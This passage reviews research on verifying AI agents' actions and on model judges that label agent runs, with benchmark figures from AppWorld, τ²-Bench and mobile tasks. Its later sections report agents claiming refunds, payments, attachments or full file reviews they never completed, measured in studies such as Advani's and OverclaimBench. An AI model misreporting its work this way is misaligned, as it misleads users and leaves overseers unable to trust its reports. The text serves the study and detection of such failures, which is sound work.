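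The main test of BlackSwan was AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which agents handle requests for fictional users. On its 417 harder tasks, a Qwen3.5-27B agent succeeded 84.7% of the time with BlackSwan and 58.4% without any checking. The best competitor, a confirming method called ACCORD, reached 69.8% according to its own paper. That comparison is a little uncertain because ACCORD's code wasn't public, and a reimplementation by Oh and colleagues reached only 63.5%. With the model's extended reasoning switched off, the agent succeeded 81.5% of the time with BlackSwan, 48.0% without checking and 56.3% with the best competitor. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BlackSwan raised success from 38.1% to 50.8%.

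These gains don't show how much looking for contrary evidence helps, because BlackSwan also differs from its competitors in other ways, such as making the agent read a tool's documentation before using it. A separate experiment on the harder tasks, with extended reasoning off, varied whether the agent looked for supporting or contrary evidence and whether it wrote its list in advance.

| | List written before testing | No written list |
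|---|---|---|
| Look for ways the action is wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Look for conditions the action needs | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors instead of confirmation added 5.6 points when the agent had a written list and almost nothing when it didn't. This gives some support to the argument about confirming checks, but the difference explains only a small part of BlackSwan's lead. With a written list, the version that looked for confirmation still beat every competing method that used the same model.

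The records of failed runs give more direct evidence. In 53% of ACCORD's failures, none of its checks covered the app where the error was, compared with 11% for BlackSwan. BlackSwan also handles the action that ends a task differently, by trying to identify what remains undone. It rejected that action in 20.7% of the runs that eventually failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded, while ACCORD rejected it in 1.8% of failed runs and 4.1% of successful ones. BlackSwan's 2.9% may include runs that succeeded because the rejection led the agent to fix something.

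BlackSwan rejected 54% of the actions it examined. With three of the four models tested, it completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, but cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much. It can also get stuck on ambiguous instructions, because it can't find out what the user meant by querying the environment.

### Checks that don't depend on a model's judgment

Ordinary software can do some of this work. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a tool that checks shell commands (text instructions to a computer) before an agent runs them. The tool checks whether the syntax is valid, whether the named program exists and whether that program's help text lists the options used. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Once it had stored a program's options, it took about 2.5 milliseconds per command.

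The syntax and program checks caught half of the errors. Every false alarm came from the option check, because help texts are often incomplete. A cautious operator could therefore block commands that fail the first two checks and only warn about suspicious options.

Four-fifths of the test commands were invalid, which is unlikely in practice. If only 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, about two in three alarms would be false at the same detection and false alarm rates. The errors were also synthetic. Althoubi tried the program on 42 commands written by a Claude model, but all were valid, so that test didn't measure how many real errors the program would catch.

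The same paper examines edits to code files, where the main danger is a silent failure, in which an edit lands in the wrong place without an error message. Some agents specify edits by line number, and 99.1% of these edits silently corrupted the file when another change had moved the text by a single line. Edits that quote the exact text to be replaced never silently corrupted the file, because the editing program made no change unless it found exactly one match. However, only 17.6% of these edits were applied after the file had changed.

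An airline tool that cancels "the second booking on the list" will cancel the wrong one if the list changes, and will still report success. If the tool instead requires the booking reference and the passenger's name, it can reject the request when they don't match. However, static checks that a command is valid or a booking is correctly identified can't establish whether the action is a good idea. A valid command can delete the wrong files, and the customer may have wanted to keep the booking.

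Software can also read the system's state again after the action. For the flight agent, this means looking up the refund record instead of relying on the tool's reply. Wang tested this kind of check with three models on simulated systems. In some runs, a tool reported success although the requested change hadn't happened, and in others it reported failure although the change had happened. Wang paired each run with one that had the same task, fault and model but didn't give the agent access to the check.

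Across 144 matched pairs, re-reading the state reduced incorrect final claims, whether of success or failure, by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5). The reduction was 35 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough to avoid the false claims. In a smaller test of 27 pairs where only part of a change had gone through, re-reading made claims more accurate by 52 points. Because Wang injected the faults deliberately, the results show how much the check helps when a tool misreports, but not how often that happens.

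The check is limited by the information in the record. If the agent looks up the refund a second after requesting it, the status may be "pending", so the agent can't yet tell whether the refund succeeded. A "processed" status also wouldn't show that the card was closed, as in the earlier example.

### Mismatched purposes and unnoticed failures

An agent can also fail by taking an action that doesn't fit its own stated purpose. If the flight agent writes that it will refund the fare difference and then calls the voucher tool, the tool may issue the voucher correctly, so a check on its result would pass.

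*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a diagnostic system that gives a language model the purpose of an agent's previous step, the action that this purpose implies, and the tool and arguments that the agent actually used. The model judges whether the type of action and the choice of tool fit the purpose, and whether the action advances the task. It also classifies any mismatch, for example as a misused tool or as progress that the agent only imagined.

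Bi and colleagues combined this test with nine others in AgentScope and tried it on 303 runs into which they had inserted errors. It identified the exact step that caused the failure in 28% to 35% of runs, depending on the model, and the type of error in 42% to 46%. The best simpler method found the right step in 18%. All of these runs had failed, so the results don't show how often AgentScope would report an error in a successful run.

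Even an obvious mismatch is useful only if the agent reacts to it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of whether agents notice that an action did nothing. The researchers freeze a run just before a critical decision, ask a model for the next action and have a second model judge whether that action fits what the agent could see. In one case, an agent was sending passwords to colleagues through an office chat system. It tried to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but its command was wrong and the screen still showed Mike Chen's. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

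Zhang and colleagues found that leading models of the time made several recurring errors, including assuming that an earlier action had succeeded. Those models are now more than a year old. Unlike in the refund problem, the evidence of failure was on the screen. If the agent had explicitly compared the screen with the expected effect, "the conversation with Mark is open", it might not have sent the message.

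### When the action works and the task fails

An action can have the effect the agent expected and still be the wrong thing to do. If the flight agent cancels the old ticket before checking for seats and then finds that Friday is full, the cancellation passes its check but the customer has no flight. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a match between expectation and observation doesn't show that the agent's strategy suits the task.

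An agent can also leave out a necessary action. If it never calls the refund tool, there is no expected effect to compare with a result. Omissions were the most common error for every agent that Oh and colleagues tested on AppWorld. BlackSwan left about 16 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 25 for ACCORD. BlackSwan's end-of-task question about unfinished work is meant to catch omissions, since checks on individual actions can't find an action the agent never proposed.

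Agents also often complete tasks even though many of their actions fail. When Zhu and colleagues ran EOCV on ALFWorld with the DeepSeek-V3.2 model, 53% of the checked actions failed their check, but the agent completed 95% of the tasks. False alarms probably don't explain this, because the checker made no mistakes on the 300 labelled pairs from the same model and benchmark. The agent tried something else when an action didn't work. One therefore can't estimate a run's chance of success by multiplying the chances that each action will work.

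The cause of a failure is also harder to find when an agent can recover from its mistakes. Bi and colleagues point out that Who&When, an existing dataset of failed runs, generally marks the first mistake as the cause, although a capable agent may have corrected that mistake before something else went wrong. They built their own dataset by taking successful runs and adding errors that made the task fail.

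Whether an agent can recover from a failed action depends partly on what the action changed. An agent that tries to book a full flight has lost nothing and can look for another. But if it has already cancelled the old ticket and someone else has bought the seat, it can't get that seat back even if it notices the mistake.

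## How model judges label success and failure

Checks on single actions don't show whether the whole run succeeded, so developers often have a model judge read the trace and label the run a success or a failure. The label depends on the judge model, the evidence it is given, the criteria, the exact question and the form of the answer. If the flight agent's judge sees only the closing message, in which the agent reports that the refund is done, it has little reason to fail the run. The tool's reply, "request accepted", would give it some reason for doubt, and the refund record might show whether the refund was made.

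### What the judge sees

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, compared six judging methods on 931 recorded runs of agents operating Android phones. They adapted five methods from earlier benchmarks and wrote a simple sixth. They ran each method with five language models.

| Evidence given to the judge | Accuracy across the five models |
|---|---|
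| Last screenshot and a list of the elements on that screen | 76.4–83.8% |
| The same, plus a summary of the agent's steps | 82.8–89.3% |
| Mostly text: every action and the screen elements at each step | 79.0–88.2% |
| All screenshots, with marks where the agent tapped | 80.1–90.6% |
| Every action and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots (the simple method) | 84.9–90.9% |

The last screenshot alone is often misleading. In one run, the agent created a folder as instructed and then moved to another screen. Judges that relied on the last screenshot marked the run as a failure, although an earlier screenshot showed the folder.

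More evidence doesn't always help, however. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% accurate with 192 very small ones. With only three screenshots, adding the agent's written reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8% and made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. On web tasks, Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also received a text version of the page. These differences are small, but a confident claim of success can mislead a judge, which is another reason to leave out the agent's reasoning.

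A developer who controls the environment can also check the database. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that read images and call tools in a simulated device with 511 tools. A model judge read the conversation, the tool calls and their results. Separately, a program compared the changes in the database with those the task required and gave partial credit for near matches.

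The two methods can lead to different conclusions about which agent is better. The judge passed Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, at its medium reasoning setting, on about 36% of tasks each. The program gave Gemini an average score of 0.62 and GPT-5.4 an average of 0.81. Either Gemini's failed runs were much worse than GPT-5.4's, or the judge passed some runs that left the database in the wrong state.

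### One verdict or many

Wang and colleagues' simple method prompts the judge to assess the outcome, not the path. A run counts as a success if the agent completes the task midway and doesn't later undo it, or if it makes a mistake and then corrects it. The judge answers 1 or 0, states its confidence as high, medium or low, and gives a reason in one or two sentences.

Under these instructions, a flight agent that cancelled the old ticket without the customer's explicit yes would probably pass. This would be a corrupt success, a run that reaches the required end state by breaking rules. Ma and colleagues' judge is more likely to catch it, because it passes a run only if the agent completed the task, followed instructions, used its tools validly, avoided side effects and gave accurate information.

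A rule like this makes a judge strict even if each check is fairly accurate. If five independent checks each wrongly rejected 5% of good runs, together they would reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of good runs.

Lù and colleagues instead have their judge label separately whether the run succeeded, whether unnecessary actions could have caused side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. A run can therefore be labeled successful and still be flagged for another problem. But when their GPT-4o mini judge reported side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time, whatever combination of inputs it received. That model is small and now old, but the result shows that a judge's accuracy on one label can't be reliably inferred from its accuracy on another, even when it produces both in a single answer.

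A rubric divides the task itself into parts. In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone, such as finding a restaurant charge and its receipt. Each task has about eight criteria on average. The judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, receives every screenshot, every action and the agent's final answer. It returns an overall verdict and a verdict on each criterion, which it should mark as met only if there is clear evidence. The strongest agent overall, Claude Opus 4.6, met 81% of the criteria on average but passed only 52% of the tasks.

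Even when a task is divided into criteria, grading it requires judgment. GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with people on all 27 criteria about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but disagreed with them on 15% of the criteria about whether it had reported the right information. The reporting criteria usually matter more to the user.

Judging each step separately can produce more false passes than judging the whole run. Jang and colleagues also tried a judge that looked at each step separately and counted a criterion as met if it passed at any step. It wrongly credited 188 of 1,094 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole run. One mistaken pass was enough, and later steps could not reverse it. If the flight agent selected a Friday seat and then lost it at the payment stage, this judge could still credit the seat.

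One of the older methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison has the model write its own list of subgoals and look for each one in the screenshots. Its accuracy was 78% to 84%, lower than the simple method's with every model. With GPT-5-mini, 92% of the runs it passed were successes, but it passed only 64% of the successful runs. A run that reaches the goal by an unexpected route may miss an unnecessary subgoal.

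Judges can also label whether the evidence supports the agent's claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. If the tool has only returned "request accepted", the claim "The refund is done" is unsupported, even if the money arrives the next day. If the refund record reads "processed" but the customer has closed the card, the claim is supported even though the customer still has no money. A judge can in principle get every support label right from the trace alone, but not every success label. The drawback is that some successful runs will be labelled unsupported. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to make a social media profile private. No screenshot shows the setting switched on, but the annotators labelled the run a success.

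### How the question changes the label

The preprint *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the question put to the judge and kept the judge and the runs the same. Its main judge, JEV, is a commercial "decision model" that outputs a score or a choice instead of text. JEV scored individual actions in ALFWorld, the simulated household described above. Its input included the goal, the actions and the observations, but not the agent's reasoning or any message stating whether the task had succeeded.

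Liu and colleagues varied how much of the trace the judge saw and what it estimated. The judge saw either the whole trace or only the part up to and including the action, without the action's result. It estimated either the probability that the agent would complete the task after this action, or whether the action had made a useful contribution. On 462 runs, with the whole trace visible, the average scores were as follows.

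| Type of action | "Will the task succeed?" | "Did this action help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved a subgoal | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
| Changed nothing | 0.577 | 0.298 |

The nearly flat scores in the middle column are expected, because once the judge can see how the run ended, the correct answer to "will the task succeed?" is the same for every action in it. If the flight agent gets the refund after looking up the same fare rule four times, each of those look-ups was followed by success. Only the other question is about whether the look-ups contributed to that success. The five other models that Liu and colleagues tested also separated useful from empty actions better when asked about contribution.

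Decider v1.2, an open decision model, still often ranks actions that don't achieve a subgoal above actions that do. If a run has R subgoal-achieving actions, perfect scoring would put them all in the top R. Decider left 36.5% of them out, even with the whole trace and the better question.

The rest of the trace can change how helpful an action appears. In one run, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. Given only the trace up to each action, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 for helpfulness and opening the microwave 0.20. Given the whole trace, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. The premature placement still scored fairly high, although the agent had to undo it.

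Judging in hindsight can also give credit for luck. If the flight agent cancels the old ticket before checking for seats, and a seat happens to be available on Friday, the cancellation will look helpful in the finished trace even though it was a bad decision. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a score based on the whole trace comes too late to block the action.

They then used JEV's scores to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the standard method they started from, the model attempts each task several times and learns to favour what it did in the more successful attempts. Every action in an attempt gets about the same credit, including the useless ones. Liu and colleagues changed the credit for each action to

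A = A_outcome + 0.5 (s − s̄),

where A_outcome is the usual credit, s is JEV's score for the action and s̄ is the average score over all attempts at that task. The table gives the trained model's success rate on ALFWorld and on WebShop, the simulated store.

| Scores used in training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Trace so far, "will it succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
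| Trace so far, "did it help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole trace, "will it succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole trace, "did it help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The combination that best separated useful actions from empty ones also trained the best model. Liu and colleagues took the outcome-only figures from an earlier paper, so comparisons among the other four rows are more reliable. Each average comes from three evaluations of the same trained model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The 14-point gap on ALFWorld between the two whole-trace questions is probably too large to be chance, but the 3-point gap on WebShop could be chance.

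JEV completed 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself. It often placed an object before heating or cleaning it, as in the mug example. A model can therefore be a useful judge of tasks it usually fails, at least on text tasks like these, with up to 30 actions.

### Agreement with people

Researchers test judges by comparing their labels with labels from people who reviewed the same runs. How reliable the human labels are depends on how many people reviewed each run and how they settled disagreements. For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues' benchmark of 1,302 web runs, six experts labelled the runs and discussed ambiguous cases. A second expert labelled a subset, and the two experts agreed on whether the run succeeded 89.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues had nine graduate students review runs, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time,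 and the students settled disagreements by discussion. Jang and colleagues had four annotators, with only one labelling each run. Ma and colleagues had three experts label the same 100 runs and used the majority label. The average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.78.

The table shows the best judge from each of the first two studies and the standard judge from the other two.

| Study | Runs | Judge | Agreement with people | False pass rate | Successes rejected |
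|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | 1,302 (1,106 for testing), web | GPT-4o | Precision 69.8%, recall 83.1% | Not reported | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues | 931, Android | Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9%, κ ≈ 0.82 | 15% | 4% |
| Jang and colleagues | 128, iPhone | GPT-5.4 Mini | 89%, κ = 0.77 | 8% | 15% |
| Ma and colleagues | 100, tool use with images | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86%, κ = 0.71 | 4% | 27% |

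The kappa and false pass rate in Wang and colleagues' row are calculated from their published precision and recall. The figure for Jang and colleagues' judge, which passed 6 of the 76 runs that people failed, is calculated from their published error counts.

In the last three rows, the false pass rate falls as agreement falls, so an operator who chose the judge with the highest agreement would also get the one that passes the largest share of failures. The studies differ in their tasks, agents and models, so the table can't show which model judges best. But the pattern fits the judges' instructions, since Wang and colleagues' prompt gives credit for any route to the goal, while Ma and colleagues' judge fails a run that breaks any of five criteria.

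In the second row, the judge agrees with the human label 90.9% of the time and people agree with one another 88.4% of the time, but these figures are not directly comparable. The judge is compared with the final label, after discussion, while the human figure compares two individuals who can both make mistakes. If annotators err independently and equally often, pairwise agreement of 88.4% means that each is right about 94% of the time, because 0.938² + 0.062² ≈ 0.884. By that estimate, a typical annotator is somewhat more accurate than the best judge.

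A larger model can be a worse judge. On the same 128 iPhone runs, the full version of GPT-5.4 agreed with people less (kappa 0.51) than GPT-5.4 Mini did (0.77). The full version rejected 27 runs that people had passed and passed one that they had failed. Agreement also varied with the model that produced the runs. GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with people on 89% of Opus 4.6's runs, 75% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 81% of its own. The last two percentages come from only 32 runs each, so the true differences could be much smaller or larger.

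Wang and colleagues examined the hardest runs, defined as those that at least four of the five older judging methods got wrong. GPT-5-mini had 48 such runs and was mostly too strict, rejecting 30 that had succeeded. Qwen2.5-VL had 78 and was nearly always too lenient, passing 71 that had failed. It accepted partly finished work or missed conditions in the instructions, for example by accepting any car park when the user had asked for the nearest.

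A vote among the five methods would have been wrong in all of these cases. Only 22 runs were on both lists, so comparing verdicts from two different models would probably expose more errors than asking one model in five different ways. A person could then review the runs where the models disagree.

The best type of judge also depends on its purpose. Wang and colleagues tested 30 combinations of method and model as judges, and compared each judge's ranking of agents with the ranking based on human labels. Judges with higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, tended to rank the agents more accurately (rank correlation 0.90). Precision alone did not correlate with ranking accuracy (0.00). A judge can achieve high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, which may penalise some agents more than others.

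### Judges that act

A judge can check the outcome directly instead of relying on the record the agent left behind. For example, it can open a file the agent says it saved or look up a refund it says it issued. Wang and colleagues mention two such systems for agents that operate screens, VAGEN and ProRe, as well as AJ-Bench, a 2026 benchmark that tests these judges on search, data systems and desktop tasks.

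The advantage of judges that can inspect the environment over judges that only read depends on why the readers fail. One agent in Wang and colleagues' collection had to create a note with a given name and text. The screenshots showed the right name and text in the editor, and nearly all the Qwen judges passed the run, but the agent had never saved the note. A judge that looked for the file would have found that it didn't exist. In another run, the agent added songs to a playlist queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed its contents. A judge could have checked them by opening the queue.

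These cases are a minority of the hardest errors. Wang and colleagues attribute nine of GPT-5-mini's 48 and two of Qwen's 78 to changes that the screenshots didn't show or didn't confirm. Access to the environment might have prevented some of the others, including the unsaved note, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads the instruction. For example, a judge that overlooks the user's request for the nearest car park probably won't check the distances.

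A judge that inspects the environment itself should have read-only access, because calling a refund tool to test it might pay the customer twice. The environment may also have changed since the run ended, so a booking that is missing today might have existed yesterday. Like the agent, the judge can't check whether the refund has reached the customer's account.

### When everyone sees the same trace

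Suppose 100 runs of the flight agent end with "request accepted", and a fare rule later blocks ten of the refunds. An annotator who reads the traces passes all 100 runs, and so does the judge. They agree completely, but the judge's false pass rate is 100% because it passed all ten runs in which the customer got no refund. Using three annotators wouldn't help, because they would all be missing the same information.

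Wang and colleagues' data allow a rough check on how often this matters. Some of their runs come from AndroidWorld, a benchmark with programs that inspect the phone's state to determine whether the agent succeeded. The programs agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of these 205 runs and disagreed on 11. The paper counts the disagreements as errors by the programs, but some could instead be mistakes by the annotators, who worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning. A judge that inspected the phone and was always right would be marked wrong on every run the annotators mislabeled.

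Automatic checks also make mistakes. On the web tasks in AgentRewardBench, the benchmarks' own checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. A check that accepts only one listing, for example, will fail an agent that finds a different listing that also meets the request. The experts could look beyond the trace by opening the website when the screenshots weren't enough, which makes it more likely that many of the disagreements were errors in the automatic checks.

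For the flight agent, the most reliable label would come from checking the customer's account a week or two later. Neither the judge nor the annotator can do that on the day of the run, but a developer could later check a small random sample of runs to measure how often each is wrong.

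## When agents claim success and judges believe them

Suppose a fare rule blocks the flight agent's refund, but the agent tells the customer the refund is done. This is a false success, a failed run that the agent reports as completed. If the agent had written that it couldn't arrange the refund and passed the customer to a clerk, the run would be an honest failure. The outcome Y is 0 in both cases, but after an honest failure the customer knows the money isn't coming.

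A false success is an agent's claim to have achieved a goal it didn't achieve, while a false pass is a judge's mistake in passing a failed run. Either can occur without the other. If an agent falsely claims to have issued a refund, a judge that looks up the refund record can still correctly fail the run. A judge can also wrongly pass a run in which the agent honestly reports failure, for instance by treating a polite transfer to a clerk as a solution. A false success may be an honest mistake, as when the agent takes "request accepted" to mean that the refund has gone through.

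### How often agents report failures as successes

The workshop paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in 9,876 runs on τ²-Bench, the customer service benchmark, and 1,879 runs on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. The τ²-Bench runs came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark's program, which compares the final state of the environment with the required one, marked 1,730 of these runs as failures.

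Advani sorted these failures by searching each agent's closing message for set phrases. "Successfully" and "has been", for example, counted as claims of completion, while "I cannot" and "shall I proceed" counted as signs that the agent hadn't finished. A run was a false success if the message contained only claims of completion, an honest failure if it contained only signs of non-completion, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

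| Domain | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The 616 false successes make up about 6% of all runs. Only 15 were in telecom, where the simulated customer can independently check whether a fix worked. Advani suggests that this may suppress false claims. However, telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can do this, and it differs from the others in many ways.

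The rates also varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model writes long reasoning before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had.

The phrase search doesn't test whether the agent's claim is true. If the flight agent refunds the wrong amount and accurately reports that amount, the run still counts as a false success. Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 91.5% of 200 failures, but like the phrase search, they classified how the agent ended the conversation. Some of the 616 cases may therefore be mistakes the agent didn't notice, rather than invented refunds or bookings.

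The AppWorld labels don't rely on the phrase search. Agents there finish a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and Advani compared this status with the results of the benchmark's own tests. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success", so the study kept only the other two. Of their 1,879 failures with a recorded status, 1,425 (76%) were marked "success". Another 1,042 runs ended without a status, and if all of them failed, the share of failures reported as successes drops to 49%. The agents used models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, which are now more than two years old, so both percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

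### Judges compared with word counts

Advani then asked five models to judge whether the agent had completed the task in 295 of the τ²-Bench runs, and to give their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. In some conditions the judge saw no closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tool outputs. In others it had to work through a checklist or review the trace turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's specification, including its list of expected actions.

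The table gives the AUROC for separating false successes from real successes in three of these conditions.

| Judge | Full trace | Closing message removed | Full trace and benchmark specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

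No condition scored above 0.640. On AppWorld, where three judges saw the agent's sequence of calls, the best score was 0.537.

For comparison, Advani trained simple classifiers on the same benchmarks. The classifiers count the words and pairs of adjacent words in a trace, give less weight to the common ones, and learn which counts are associated with false success. For AppWorld, the "words" are the agent's calls, such as reading a shopping cart or placing an order. The scores below are for a version built from decision trees.

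| Runs used for testing | τ²-Bench | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.940 | 0.972 |
| From a model not seen in training | 0.913 | 0.856 |
| From tasks not seen in training | 0.825 | 0.953 |
| From airline after training on retail, or the reverse | 0.665 | Not applicable |

The classifiers are also fast, taking about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds. On τ²-Bench they transferred well to new models, but they had been trained on other models' attempts at the same tasks. Data on which tasks tend to go wrong would help a lot, and the lack of it probably explains the lower score on unseen tasks.

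Changing the domain hurt performance more. A classifier trained on retail conversations would do little better than guessing on an airline's conversations. Adding labelled runs from the new domain can recover some of the loss. With 100 examples of each class, a simpler version of the classifier (logistic regression) improved from 0.69 to 0.83, although the decision-tree version got worse. The age of the models behind the training runs also matters, and a classifier trained on runs by 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs by newer models.

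### Whether the comparison was fair

The AppWorld comparison was not fair because the classifiers and judges had different tasks. The classifiers had learned to tell false successes from honest failures, while the judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. All 200 runs in the judges' test had failed, half of each kind, so the right answer was always "no". A perfect judge that gave this answer with the same confidence every time would have an AUROC of 0.5. The gap between 0.95 and 0.54 therefore doesn't show that judges are worse at detecting failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores, between 0.27 and 0.37, do suggest that false successes looked more complete to it than honest failures did.

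On τ²-Bench, judges and classifiers both had to separate false successes from real ones. The classifier also scored 0.834 on the judges' set of runs, although Advani doesn't say whether any of those runs were in its training data.

The labels still gave the classifier some help, because every false success had to contain one of the listed claims and none of the listed signs of non-completion, while a real success could end in any wording. A classifier could use that difference without any evidence about the outcome. Advani checked for this by removing the 30 most influential terms, which lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. A classifier that was not given the closing message scored 0.924. These results make it unlikely that the classifier was only matching phrases. But at least the first check used a random sample of runs, where the classifier could also use what it had learned about the tasks.

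Telecom may also have helped, because it supplied 44% of the real successes and only 2% of the false ones. If the three domains were pooled, a classifier that only recognised telecom conversations would have an AUROC of about 0.71. The tests between airline and retail exclude this shortcut, and the classifiers scored between 0.66 and 0.70 on them. The best judge scored 0.64 without training on any domain. For an operator with no labelled runs, the classifiers' advantage may be small.

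Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. When each flagged 10%, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms, and the judge found 13%. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would find only 22% of the false successes. The judge still did poorly, since flagging runs at random would have found 10%.

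In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures to claim success. The classifier changed its verdict to "false success" on ten of them. Advani treats these changes as a weakness, but the rewritten runs were false successes by the paper's own definition, so the greater concern is that the verdict stayed the same on the other 40.

Most of the judges were old by the standards of late 2026. The most recent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best, and newer models may well do better. Sonnet's score of 0.632 when it had the list of expected actions is the hardest result to dismiss, because a judge that carefully compared this list with the agent's tool calls should have scored much higher.

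### How judges can still agree with people

Judges in the studies described earlier agreed with people on 86% to 91% of runs. This agreement is compatible with Advani's results, partly because false successes are usually a small share of a test set. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 runs of the flight agent, with failures divided roughly as on τ²-Bench.

| Type of run | Number | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|
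| Real success | 800 | 760 |
| Honest failure | 130 | 13 |
| False success | 70 | 56 |

The judge classifies 89% of the runs correctly, with a kappa of 0.64, but it passes 80% of the false successes. Its AUROC for separating false successes from real ones is only 0.58. Its overall accuracy is high because most runs succeed and because failures are easy to judge when the agent admits them.

The evidence a judge sees and the wording of its questions matter too. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. Three agents carried out 12 office and customer service tasks, and a model judge checked each run against up to 15 criteria for correctness and safety. The judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Where possible, it answered factual questions, such as whether any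 email disclosed an API key, instead of deciding whether the agent had succeeded.

Agents in this test also claimed things they hadn't done. One emailed a new employee to say the staff handbook was attached, but the call to the email tool contained no attachment. The judge detected this and marked the criterion as unmet. In a flight-booking task, an agent clicked "Pay" and reported a message confirming payment, although no such message appeared in any tool output. It then added the flights to a calendar and told the user the booking was complete.

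Baek and colleagues report that the judge could generally identify false claims like these, but don't give a detection rate. In a sample of runs, the judge agreed with people on 95.6% of the criteria in the Korean institute's tests and 99.3% in the Singaporean institute's. Agents met most criteria, so a judge that marked everything as met would also have agreed with people fairly often.

The judge could see the missing attachment in a single tool call, and it had a specific criterion that pointed to it. On τ²-Bench, a judge may have to calculate a refund from the airline's rules to see that the amount is wrong, and Advani's judges had to find such errors while answering a general question about completion. Task-specific questions would probably have helped them, but neither study tested both kinds of question on the same runs.

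### Overclaiming by recent agents

An agent can also misreport its work without failing at the task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. In its test, OverclaimBench, agents are asked to review between 100 and 519 files and write a one-page brief. The five scenarios include a security audit, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. All the files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the task is long but feasible.

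Software recorded which files each agent opened, and even a single line unique to a file was enough for that file to count. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's report with the record and sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or explicitly claimed to have read everything.

| Model | Reviews that covered every file | Incomplete reviews that claimed full coverage | Incomplete reviews that didn't mention the gap |
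|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% |
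| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% |

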